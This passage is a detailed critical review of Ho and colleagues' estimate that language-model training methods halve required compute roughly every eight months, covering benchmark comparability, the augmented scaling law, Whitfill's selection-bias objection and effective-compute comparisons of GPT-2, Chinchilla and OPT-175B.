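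A cleaner solution is to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the raw text and so does not depend on the vocabulary. *The Pile* used this measure to compare GPT-2 with GPT-3, and Rae and colleagues used it for most of their language-modelling results. It came too late to help with comparisons to older models, whose developers had mostly published perplexities.

The correction does not remove every effect of the vocabulary. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching from words to pieces of words lowered perplexity by about 30 percent in an older kind of network that was otherwise unchanged. The field made this switch around the time of the first GPT models, which could make progress in those years look faster than it was. To test for this, Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size to their statistical model, and the estimated halving time changed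 only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because most models in their data had nearly the same vocabulary size on each benchmark.

A model's score also depends on its context length, the amount of preceding text available to it. Megatron-LM can use up to 1,024 tokens. Gopher was trained with 2,048, and its design allows longer passages at test time. Scoring a long text in separate blocks takes the least compute, but the model then has almost no context at the start of each block. Shoeybi and colleagues instead moved a 1,024-token window forward 32 tokens at a time and scored only the last 32, so nearly every prediction had at least 992 tokens of context. Larger steps take less compute, but Ho and colleagues estimate that they can raise perplexity by around 10 percent.

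Ho and colleagues also roughly estimated how much longer contexts had contributed over the years. They combined published measurements of how loss falls as context lengthens with data on how context lengths had grown. By their estimate, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 percent of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Since they estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, longer contexts would lower it by 1 to 6 percent a year.

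It is debatable whether this should count as an error. Researchers had to invent more efficient methods before models could handle long contexts, and Ho and colleagues suggest that this may have been fairly important algorithmic progress. But a developer can also get a better score by testing an existing model with a longer window, which is not progress in training.

Preprocessing is a smaller issue. The published version of WikiText-103 has odd spacing around punctuation, left over from splitting the text into words, and such spacing is rare in the ordinary web pages used to train some models. OpenAI and Nvidia corrected the spacing before testing. According to Ho and colleagues, this improved GPT-2's perplexity by about 10 percent.

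Finally, many early models were trained only on the benchmark's own training text, while GPT-2 and its successors were trained on large general collections and tested without training on the benchmark's text. This difference could favour either group, because the early models had far less training text, but all of it closely resembled the test.

The two scores in *Language acquisition* may not be directly comparable because they may be in different units. The smallest GPT-2 scored 37.5 as OpenAI released it, while models of the same design scored 28 after training only on WikiText-103. If 28 is an average over pieces of words, which the standard software would produce by default, it corresponds to about 39 per word using Megatron-LM's ratio, and the advantage of training on the benchmark disappears.

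Ho and colleagues conclude that these inconsistencies do not seriously undermine their results, because test procedures are unlikely to have improved enough to lower perplexity by 10 percent every year. That argument is reasonable for an average over hundreds of models and roughly a decade, but it is much less reassuring for any particular pair of models. GPT-2 and Turing-NLG are only one year apart, and a one-time change in test procedure that lowers perplexity by 30 percent equals more than three years of progress at the estimated rate.

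### Finding later models with the same loss

Hernandez and Brown had measured progress in image recognition by matching later models to the performance of an earlier one. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues did the same for language models at three levels of performance. For each level, they chose a range of losses, gathered the models whose losses fell within it, and fitted a trend to those models' training compute over time.

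| Level of performance | Range of loss | Equivalent perplexity | Halving time | Implied saving over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 17.6–21.3 | 14.9 months | 5-fold |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 16.3–18.7 | 5.9 months | 69-fold |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.5–10.2 | 6.9 months | 37-fold |

In all three trends, later models need less compute. Ho and colleagues summarise the saving as between 5-fold and 100-fold from 2019 to 2023. Their sentence also includes the words "per year", which must be a slip, because even a fivefold saving each year would mean a halving time of about five months, shorter than in any of the three trends.

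The slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of 2.5, but most of the difference is probably noise from having few models to work with. The "Megatron-LM" range fits the 355-million-parameter version, which has a loss of 2.96, and not the 8.3-billion-parameter version, whose loss of 2.38 is well outside it. The "Megatron-LM" target is therefore slightly easier than the GPT-2 target, and the two ranges overlap. Methods can hardly have improved at such different speeds for two nearly identical targets.

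The width of the ranges adds to the noise. By the 0.050 exponent, a model at the better end of the GPT-2 range performs as if it had been trained with about 2.7 times the compute of one at the worse end. If a model from 2019 and one from 2022 both fall in this range, and the later one used a tenth of the compute, the halving time appears to be 11 months. But if the earlier model was at the better end and the later one at the worse end, the later model would have needed 2.7 times as much compute to match the earlier one, and the halving time would be 19 months.

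The Gopher range is far wider, spanning a factor of about 75 in equivalent compute, so Chinchilla counts as equal to a model barely better than Turing-NLG. The range also covers a short period, since Gopher dates from December 2021 and the data end in 2023.

Ho and colleagues do not rely on these halving times because the results depend too much on the loss level chosen, and too few later models have both a similar loss and a known amount of training compute. There may also be a selection effect. By 2023 a developer had little reason to publish a model that was only as good as GPT-2, except perhaps to show how little compute it needed, and such models would make progress look faster than it was for the field as a whole. They base their main estimate instead on a single fitted formula, which avoids having to choose a loss level.

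## Estimating how fast training methods improved

Ho and colleagues fitted a single formula, which adds the date to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The original law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has no term for better methods, so it gives the same loss (L) for a 2014 model and a 2022 model with the same number of parameters (N) and amount of training text (D).

### The models behind the estimate

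Ho and colleagues collected roughly 410 models and could use about 231 of them, which date from 2012 to 2023. They took most scores from papers and measured 25 models themselves. A little over half of the usable models are not transformers, and most of those are recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, compressed models and models that look up text in a database as they make predictions, because such models probably follow different scaling laws. They also kept at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper share most of their methods and so are not independent evidence. This limit removed about 50 more models. Before it was applied, the OPT paper alone had supplied 14.

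In this dataset, D is the number of tokens in the training text, not counting repeated passes, and this choice affects the results. Under this definition, GPT-2's D is about 10 billion tokens, although the model probably processed around 420 billion.

### Adding the date to the scaling law

Better methods can make a model perform as if it had more parameters than it really has, or as if it had trained on more text. Ho and colleagues therefore define effective parameters and effective data, and assume that both grow exponentially with calendar time:

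N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y0 is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D were 0.9, each token would have the effect of e^0.9, or about 2.5, tokens a year earlier. If g_N were also zero, a model trained on 10 billion tokens would do as well as a model of the same size from the previous year trained on about 25 billion.

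Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

Here α_param and β_data are the ordinary scaling exponents. The new coefficients, α_year = α_param × g_N and β_year = β_data × g_D, describe how quickly the two error terms shrink over time when N and D stay the same.

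The growth rates are therefore ratios of coefficients, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers. For data, g_D = β_year / β_data.

Effective data doubles after a time T_D for which e^(g_D × T_D) = 2. Solving for T_D, and doing the same for parameters, gives:

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. When two growing quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add, and a doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate. The doubling time for effective compute, T_C, therefore satisfies:

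1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

### From coefficients to months

Ho and colleagues fitted the full formula with separate values of A and B for each of the three benchmarks, since some text is harder to predict, and without E, which they could not estimate well from such noisy data. The first preprint, from March 2024, gives the coefficients below, which determine the growth rates and doubling times.

| | Exponent | Yearly coefficient | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
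|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 11.8 years |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Compute | | | 0.96 | 8.7 months |

For data, for example, the doubling time is 0.693 × 0.040 / 0.036 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months. At the total growth rate of 0.96, effective compute would grow about 2.6-fold in a year even if physical compute stayed the same.

The published figure is slightly different because Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 resampled versions of the dataset and took the median doubling time, which was 8.4 months. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

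Adding the two growth rates ignores how a developer would divide compute between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the loss falls when a developer doubles compute and divides it optimally, and then how long progress in methods would take to lower the loss by the same amount. The result was 8.6 months, so the simplification makes little difference.

### Choosing the formula

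There are many reasonable ways to add progress to a scaling law. Each benchmark could have its own rate of progress, transformers could have their own exponents, or the exponents could change over time. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 such formulas, each with six strengths of regularisation, for a total of 90 specifications. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps coefficients small unless the data support larger ones.

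They compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means removing one language model from the dataset, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A formula with too many adjustable parameters tends to do badly on this test because it fits chance patterns in the data that don't help predict new cases.

The table shows the lowest average squared error for several kinds of formula in the first preprint.

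| Where the formula allows progress | Error |
|---|---|
| In both terms, at separate rates (the preferred formula) | 0.0486 |
| In the data term only | 0.0487 |
| In the parameter term only | 0.0493 |
| In both terms, at one shared rate | 0.0490 |
| Only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
| Nowhere | 0.0631 |

Leaving out progress raises the error by about 30 percent. This is good evidence that later models have lower losses than their size and data would predict, whatever the reason. Allowing progress only through changes in the exponents is hardly more accurate than leaving it out.

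One formula had a very slightly lower error than the preferred one, at 0.0485. It used a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, and Ho and colleagues rejected it because it was more complicated and would not have produced a single overall rate. Combining the doubling times from the ten best formulas gave a median of 7.8 months, so the central estimate does not depend much on the choice of formula.

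The preferred formula explains about 91 percent of the variation in loss among held-out models, but most of that variation is easy to explain because the models span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The formula's error in predicting loss is about 0.22 (the square root of 0.0486), which corresponds to an error of about 25 percent in perplexity. A year of progress changes perplexity by only about 10 percent. The formula can therefore estimate an average trend across many models, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular model was ahead of that trend.

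### Better use of parameters or better use of data

The dataset is not enough to distinguish better use of data from better use of parameters. In the table of errors, a formula that puts all progress in the data term predicts new models about as well as one that puts it all in the parameter term. This is a strong reason not to read the coefficients literally, as showing that nearly all progress came from using data better and that developers barely improved their use of parameters in a decade.

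In the first preprint, neither kind of progress is statistically significant on its own. The 95 percent confidence intervals for α_year (−0.058 to 0.032) and β_year (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero.

The total is steadier because the errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel. Resampled datasets that give a high α_year give a low β_year, and vice versa. Models grew over the same years in which they were trained on more text and with better methods, so a fit can attribute an improvement to either term without changing its predictions much. The sum of the two coefficients was positive in about 95 percent of 1,000 resampled datasets.

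Anson Ho recalls the same instability in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted credit for most of the gains from data to parameters, while the overall result for compute was much more stable. Better data may still have driven most of the progress, but this decomposition is very weak evidence for that.

### Whether the pace changed

A constant exponential trend spreads progress evenly over the years, although some inventions clearly matter more than others. To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The fitted reduction was 4.6 percent. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, they calculated that this was equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At one doubling every 8.4 months, the transformer,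 published in 2017, may have contributed as much as about two years of ordinary progress.

They also tested directly for a change of pace by giving the formula one rate of progress before the start of a chosen year and another afterwards. They tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017 and usually small for the other years.

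The 2017 result is weak evidence that the transformer sped up progress, because Ho and colleagues had little data from before 2017 and only one of their five attempts gave a striking result. They conclude that there was no strong sign of a drastic speed-up, and add that their method could easily miss a smaller one. It could also miss a small slowdown. The eight-month estimate is an average over about a decade, so it is a poor guide to the rate over a short period such as the three years between GPT-2 and Chinchilla.

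### Why the interval widened

Ho and colleagues revised their results for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published the paper in late 2024. The estimate in the abstract stayed at "approximately every 8 months", but the uncertainty grew. The first preprint gives a 95 percent interval of around 5 to 14 months. The interval in the conference abstract is around 2 to 22 months, even though its confidence level is only 90 percent.

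| Version | Preferred formula | Several formulas combined |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5–14.3) | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5–17.6) |
| NeurIPS version | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3–11.3) | 7.5 months (90%: 1.7–22.5) |
| NeurIPS version, 95% interval | 2.4–14.8 months | 0.9–24.6 months |

Much of the apparent change comes from quoting a different column. The abstract of the preprint uses the interval for the preferred formula, while the later abstract uses the interval for several formulas combined. (One passage in the NeurIPS version labels 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95 percent interval, but a footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 for that level, so 90 percent must be correct.)

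For the later version, Ho and colleagues also rechecked their data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They changed how they combined formulas too. The preprint pooled the ten best specifications, several of which could be the same formula with different regularisation. The later version uses each formula once, at its best setting, so it covers a wider variety of assumptions and better shows how much the answer depends on them.

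The estimated yearly gain in efficiency ranges from about 45 percent, for a doubling time of 22.5 months, to more than 100-fold, for one of 1.7 months. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the extremely fast end of this range. Their figure for the total gain between 2014 and 2023, about 22,000-fold, also relies on a combined estimate of this kind, and any error in the doubling time compounds over those nine years.

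The corrected coefficients also confirm that the split between parameters and data means little. The new α_year is −0.001, which would mean that developers became slightly worse at using parameters, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Other checks in the NeurIPS version gave mixed results. Ho and colleagues classified about 13 percent of the models as having trained on the benchmark's test text as well as its training text. Restricting the fit to the 85 percent that had trained only on the training text gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to the main result. But the estimate became unstable when they redefined D to count every token a model processed, including repeats, and assumed a single pass where the number of passes was unknown. The 95 percent interval then ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months. A negative doubling time means that methods were getting worse, so with this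 definition the data do not clearly show progress.

That result is questionable because some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes through a small dataset, and a model learns much less from the hundredth pass than from the first. When Ho and colleagues allowed for these diminishing returns, the estimate went back to 5.8 months, with an interval of 2.4 to 16.4. Still, the sign of the estimate should ideally not depend on how the analyst fills in missing numbers.

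Ho's 2026 essay also mentions a bug that Parker Whitfill found in the paper's code. Fixing it did not change the numbers much, but Whitfill's other criticism was more serious.

### Whitfill's objection

None of these intervals accounts for bias from errors in the formula itself. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the formula does have an error that biases the answer. In the augmented scaling law, the efficiency of methods depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. That would rule out Anthropic having better methods than xAI in 2025, or either having better methods than a university.

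Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, for example in small experiments. The quality of a laboratory's methods may therefore be correlated with the amount of data it uses. If so, a statistical fit that leaves out quality will misestimate the effect of data, a problem economists call omitted-variable bias. If the differences between laboratories were random, they would add noise but would not bias the average trend.

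To show how it works, Whitfill simplifies the formula by leaving out E and the parameter term. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y0) − β × ε

The last term is new. For each model, ε measures how far its methods were ahead of or behind the average for that date. Ho and colleagues had no data on ε, so their fit leaves it out.

Suppose the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, perhaps because the same skilled engineers are responsible for both. Their models then have lower loss because of both the data and the methods, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to data. This makes the fitted β too high. Since the rate of progress is β_year / β, the estimated rate is too low.

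The opposite can also happen. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and wants only to release the leading model. Anthropic could then lead with a modest amount of data, while xAI used a massive amount and still came second. More data would go with worse methods, so data would look less useful than it is. The fitted β would be too low, and progress would appear too fast. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to the relationship between data and the quality of methods, but nobody knows the sign of that relationship.

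Whitfill used a simulation to show how large the bias could be. It kept the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, but generated the losses with data efficiency growing at 0.45 a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. Whitfill then tried to recover that rate without using ε.

| Correlation between data and quality of methods | Estimated growth rate | Implied doubling time |
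|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 a year | 4.2 years |
| 0 (no bias) | 0.45 a year | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 0.93 a year | 9 months |

With a correlation of −0.5, a true doubling time of 18 months would be estimated as 9 months, almost exactly the first preprint's figure for data. The simulation shows that a moderate correlation could double the apparent rate or cut it by more than half, but it does not show that the preprint's estimate was biased in this way. The results depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes seriously.

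### The ninefold figure

Whitfill also looked for evidence of the bias in real data. In a controlled experiment, one team trains many models with the same methods and varies only their size and data, which rules out selection. Such experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If 0.37 is correct and β_year stays at 0.036, the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. The doubling time for data would be 0.693 × 0.37 / 0.036 = 7.1 years instead of 9 months.

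The value of 0.37 is rounded from the β of 0.3658 in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). *Chinchilla Scaling* reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained 0.2849 because their fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best fit. Using their value would reduce the possible overstatement from ninefold to about sevenfold.

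Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already offered one such reason, that their data could not show which exponent was right. About 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over most of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues predict similar slopes, despite their very different exponents. The predicted slopes differ clearly only for smaller or larger training runs.

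Another likely reason is that Ho and colleagues' fit leaves out E. In the controlled experiments, the exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Without E, the fit treats the whole loss as removable, which shrinks the exponent. For a model with one billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.63, of which only 0.46 is due to limited data. One percent more data lowers that 0.46 by 0.37 percent, but it lowers the total loss by only 0.064 percent. The comparable figure in Ho and colleagues' fit is at most 0.04 percent, and about half of that if the two error terms are similar in size. Measured this way, the gap is roughly two- or threefold.

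Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because a version of their formula that included E produced nearly the same exponents. But the fitted value of E in that version was almost exactly zero for WikiText-103, whereas the estimate from the controlled experiments was about 1.8 for DeepMind's training text. A fit with E near zero will resemble one that leaves E out, so the check does not rule out the explanation.

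If the missing E explains most of the gap, the ninefold correction is mistaken. Leaving out E treats the whole loss as removable, which shrinks both β_year and β because better methods and more data reduce the same part of the loss. The rate of progress is the ratio of these two coefficients, so it would change much less than either one.

Whitfill's equations also make it hard to attribute the whole gap to selection. In the simplified formula, the fitted exponent equals β × (1 + c), where c is the change in ε that goes with a one-unit increase in ln D among models of the same date. For a β of 0.37 to produce a fitted exponent of 0.04, c would have to be −0.89, which means that a laboratory with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would use each token about eight times less efficiently.

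Selection this strong would also inflate β_year, because some of the improvement from larger datasets would be attributed to the passage of time. Under the equations, the inflation equals 0.33 times the yearly growth of ln D. If datasets grew by more than about 11 percent a year, the inflation would exceed the fitted value of 0.036, which would imply that methods were getting worse. Datasets grew much faster than that, by a factor of about 140 in the three years from GPT-2 to Chinchilla. This calculation relies on the simplifications in Whitfill's formula, but it suggests that selection explains at most part of the low exponent.

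The general objection holds even if the ninefold figure is wrong. A weaker correlation in either direction could make the true rate considerably faster or slower, and the published intervals do not account for that possibility.

### Ho's response

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepted the criticism, calling the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods "clearly false" and the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given level of capability probably falls several-fold each year. One reason is that several studies using different methods all found fast rates. Another is that a small OpenAI model from 2025 did much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, despite using the same amount of training compute. Ho estimates that this corresponds to a two- to fivefold gain each year.

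Agreement among the studies does not rule out a shared bias. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced perplexity with scores on 38 benchmarks and found rates that were higher than the 2024 estimate but broadly consistent with it. This is evidence that the result does not come from some peculiarity of Wikipedia text. But the study, like the others that Ho compares, relies on published models whose developers chose how much compute to use. If this selection biases one estimate, it may bias the others in the same direction. Whitfill has also co-written a statistical estimate of this kind, which Ho lists as threefold a year with an interval of twofold to 40-fold.

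Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. This is higher than the 2024 estimate of nearly threefold a year, partly because it includes improvements made after the main training.

The date could also be misleading because later models are usually trained with more compute, which has grown about fourfold a year for notable models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many measured gains may come from this growth in compute, because some improvements help more in larger runs.

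Whitfill suggests two ways around the selection problem. Researchers could look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods, although such events are hard to find. Or they could run experiments in which they set the compute and the methods themselves. Ho and Whitfill call for such experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

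## Placing the models on one scale starting in 2014

Ho and colleagues used their estimated rate of algorithmic progress to chart the growth of effective compute from 2014 to 2023. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. The chart shows GPT-2, Chinchilla and OPT-175B only at their physical compute, so placing them on the effective-compute scale takes one more multiplication.

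### The chart and its totals

The chart's vertical axis shows effective compute as a multiple of its 2014 level. This multiple is the growth in physical compute times the gain from algorithmic progress. Because the axis is logarithmic, the chart can show the two factors as stacked layers whose heights add up to the total.

According to Ho and colleagues, better methods had improved performance by 2023 about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They say physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, citing earlier work that found training compute doubling roughly every six months. They multiply the two to conclude that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, and they attribute slightly under two-thirds of this growth to physical compute.

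That share is on a logarithmic scale. A million is six powers of ten and 22,000 is about 4.3, so physical compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten, or 58 percent.

In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues' chart puts the growth in physical compute at 1.7 × 10^7, or 17 million-fold, although their text still gives a million. With 17 million, effective compute would have grown about 370 billion-fold, and physical compute's share would be 62 percent, which fits "slightly under two-thirds" better. Doubling exactly every six months for nine years gives only a 262,000-fold increase. A million-fold increase over that period requires doubling every 5.4 months, and a 17 million-fold increase requires doubling every 4.5 months.

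The increase in training compute since 2014 depends on which 2014 model is the starting point, and at least two choices are defensible. Epoch AI's table of notable models puts Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation model, at 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, used about 890,000 times as much, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The increase is 31 million-fold if the starting point is RNNsearch-50, a translation model from September 2014 that used only 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

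The NeurIPS chart labels four models: an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), GPT-2, Chinchilla and OPT-175B. According to the caption, each point is the model's physical training compute in its year of publication. This is easy to miss because the chart's title is "Effective compute (Relative to 2014)". Reading OPT-175B's point as its effective compute would leave out eight years of algorithmic progress, a factor of several thousand.

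### From physical to effective compute

The calculation below supplies the missing step. It is not part of Ho and colleagues' study, although it uses the preferred doubling time of 8.4 months from their first preprint:

effective compute = physical compute × 2^(m / 8.4)

Here m is the number of months from the start of January 2014 to the model's announcement. For GPT-2, m is 61.5, which gives 7.32 doublings, or a factor of about 160. The result is in "2014 FLOP", the compute that 2014 methods would have needed for the same performance if the trend held throughout.

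| Model | Announced | Months since January 2014 | Gain from methods | Physical compute (FLOP) | Calculated effective compute (2014 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 61.5 | 160 | 3 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Turing-NLG | 13 February 2020 | 73.4 | 430 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Chinchilla | 29 March 2022 | 98.9 | 3,500 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| OPT-175B | 2 May 2022 | 100.0 | 3,800 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

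On this scale, Turing-NLG had about 14 times the effective compute of GPT-2, OPT-175B about 2,500 times and Chinchilla about 4,300 times. Chinchilla used about 200 times as much physical compute as GPT-2, and improved methods account for the remaining factor of 22.

Taken literally, the table means that 2014 methods would have needed 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP to match Chinchilla. That is about four times the physical compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has trained a 2014-style network at close to that scale, so there is no direct evidence that one would match Chinchilla.

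The ratios between models are more reliable than the absolute figures. The comparison of Chinchilla with GPT-2 depends only on the 37 months between their announcements, so it would be the same if the scale started in 2010 or 2018. The absolute figures depend on the trend extending back to 2014, and Ho and colleagues had little data from before 2017.

Even the ratios are very uncertain. The preprint's 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means methods improved between 320-fold (at 4.5 months) and 6-fold (at 14.3 months) from GPT-2 to Chinchilla. Chinchilla's total lead in effective compute could therefore be between about 1,200-fold and 63,000-fold, and the uncertainty about GPT-2's physical compute widens that range.

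### What the date leaves out

The table's entry for OPT-175B shows a flaw in this approach. The model's gain from methods is 10 percent larger than Chinchilla's only because Meta announced it five weeks later. Any other model announced that day would get the same factor, however well or badly it was designed.

The date is misleading here because Meta was trying to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. If we date OPT-175B's methods to that announcement instead, the gain falls from 3,800 to about 570, and OPT-175B's effective compute becomes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a tenth of Chinchilla's. That date is probably too early, since Meta may have adopted some improvements from the intervening two years, but the difference shows that the choice of date can matter more than any plausible error in the physical compute.

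The way analysts count operations matters too, though much less. Epoch AI uses Meta's recorded total for OPT-175B, 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and lists Chinchilla at 5.8 × 10^23. These figures reduce Chinchilla's lead over OPT-175B in effective compute from 1.7-fold in the table above to 1.2-fold. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2 is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a third below the central estimate of 3 × 10^21 but well inside its range. Differences of this size are normal, since even the estimates labelled "Confident" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

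The placements do not use any model's own test score, so the published scores on WikiText-103 can serve as a rough check. By the exponent of 0.050 from the 2020 scaling laws, GPT-2's methods would have needed the following increases in compute to match the later models:

| Comparison | Increase implied by test scores | Increase in calculated effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Turing-NLG | 64-fold | 14-fold |
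| GPT-2 to Chinchilla | 1,800-fold | 4,300-fold |

The figures in each pair are within a factor of five of each other, which is fairly good agreement for such crude methods. The scores probably exaggerate Turing-NLG's lead, because OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data.

The two estimates agree much less well from Turing-NLG to Chinchilla. The scores imply a 28-fold increase in effective compute, but Chinchilla used 37 times as much physical compute, so by this estimate better methods contributed nothing. The date-based calculation gives a 300-fold increase. A likely reason for the gap is that the exponent of 0.050 comes from a formula in which loss can fall to zero. In reality, some loss is unavoidable, so improvements become harder as a model gets close to that limit, and the formula understates the effective compute that Chinchilla's score represents.

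### How the total depends on the doubling time

The 22,000-fold gain corresponds to doubling every 7.5 months for nine years. The 7.5-month figure is the combined estimate in the NeurIPS version, and small changes to it greatly change the total gain after 14 doublings. The table shows the total gain from methods between 2014 and 2023 at other doubling times, with physical compute still growing a million-fold.

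| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Gain from methods | Growth in effective compute | Physical compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Preprint, fast end of the 95% interval | 17 million | 17 trillion | 45% |
| 6.1 months | NeurIPS version, preferred formula | 210,000 | 210 billion | 53% |
| 7.5 months | NeurIPS version, several formulas combined | 22,000 | 22 billion | 58% |
| 8.4 months | Preprint, preferred formula | 7,400 | 7.4 billion | 61% |
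| 14.3 months | Preprint, slow end of the 95% interval | 190 | 190 million | 73% |

The gain from methods varies by a factor of about 90,000 across the rates. Physical compute's share varies much less and stays above half except at the fastest rate. The conclusion that added compute contributed more than better methods is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 22 billion.

The fast end of the wider NeurIPS interval, the 90 percent interval for the combined estimate, is a doubling time of 1.7 months. Rates that fast give absurd results. Efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 10^19 in nine years, so a 2023 method could have matched Seq2Seq with about four operations.

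### The missing 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and give several reasons for caution. The most important is that their data contain no gain near 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They note that such a gain would be hard to observe, because someone would have needed to train an early model with thousands of times more compute than a later model of equal quality, and early researchers seldom had that much. They still say its absence raises questions about extending the trend over many years.

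The largest reported saving from matching later models directly to earlier ones was about 100-fold between 2019 and 2023. The estimated doubling time of 8.4 months implies a 52-fold saving over those four years, which is consistent with the direct comparisons over this shorter period. Compounding that rate over nine years has no direct support.

If the 22,000-fold figure applied to Seq2Seq, a model trained with 2023 methods would match it using 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP. One of the A100 chips that Meta used for OPT-175B could perform that many operations in about 17 seconds. That much compute could train a model with 10 million parameters on about 42 million tokens, but so small a model seems very unlikely to translate as well as Seq2Seq.

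Ho and colleagues also say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform like much larger ones. Some new methods may help only in large training runs, while some old ones were efficient only in small runs. A single multiplier for each year doesn't account for either possibility.

They were more careful in another part of the study, where they used the fitted formula to predict which combinations of parameters and data would match GPT-2 or Chinchilla. They limited these predictions to parameter and token counts within a factor of 1,000 of the original model's, because they did not consider the formula reliable beyond that.

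### Dividing the credit between scale and methods

The shares above describe growth in effective compute. To measure how much each factor improved the models' predictions, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The effect of one improvement depends on which others are already in place, so the method adds the improvements one at a time in every possible order and gives each one its average effect.

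Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100 and a new one has a perplexity of 30. The old model would have reached 40 with more compute alone, or 70 with better methods alone. If we count compute first, it accounts for 60 points of the drop and methods account for the other 10. If we count methods first, they account for 30 points and compute accounts for the other 40. Averaged over the two orders, compute contributes 50 of the 70 points (71 percent) and methods contribute 20 (29 percent).

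Ho and colleagues applied this to four factors: more parameters, more training data, better use of parameters and better use of data. They compared three older models with GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher. The table gives the combined share due to better methods in the NeurIPS version. Almost all of the rest comes from more parameters and data.

| Older model | Share of methods in the improvement to GPT-2 | To GPT-3 | To Gopher |
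|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) | 5% | 7% | 13% |

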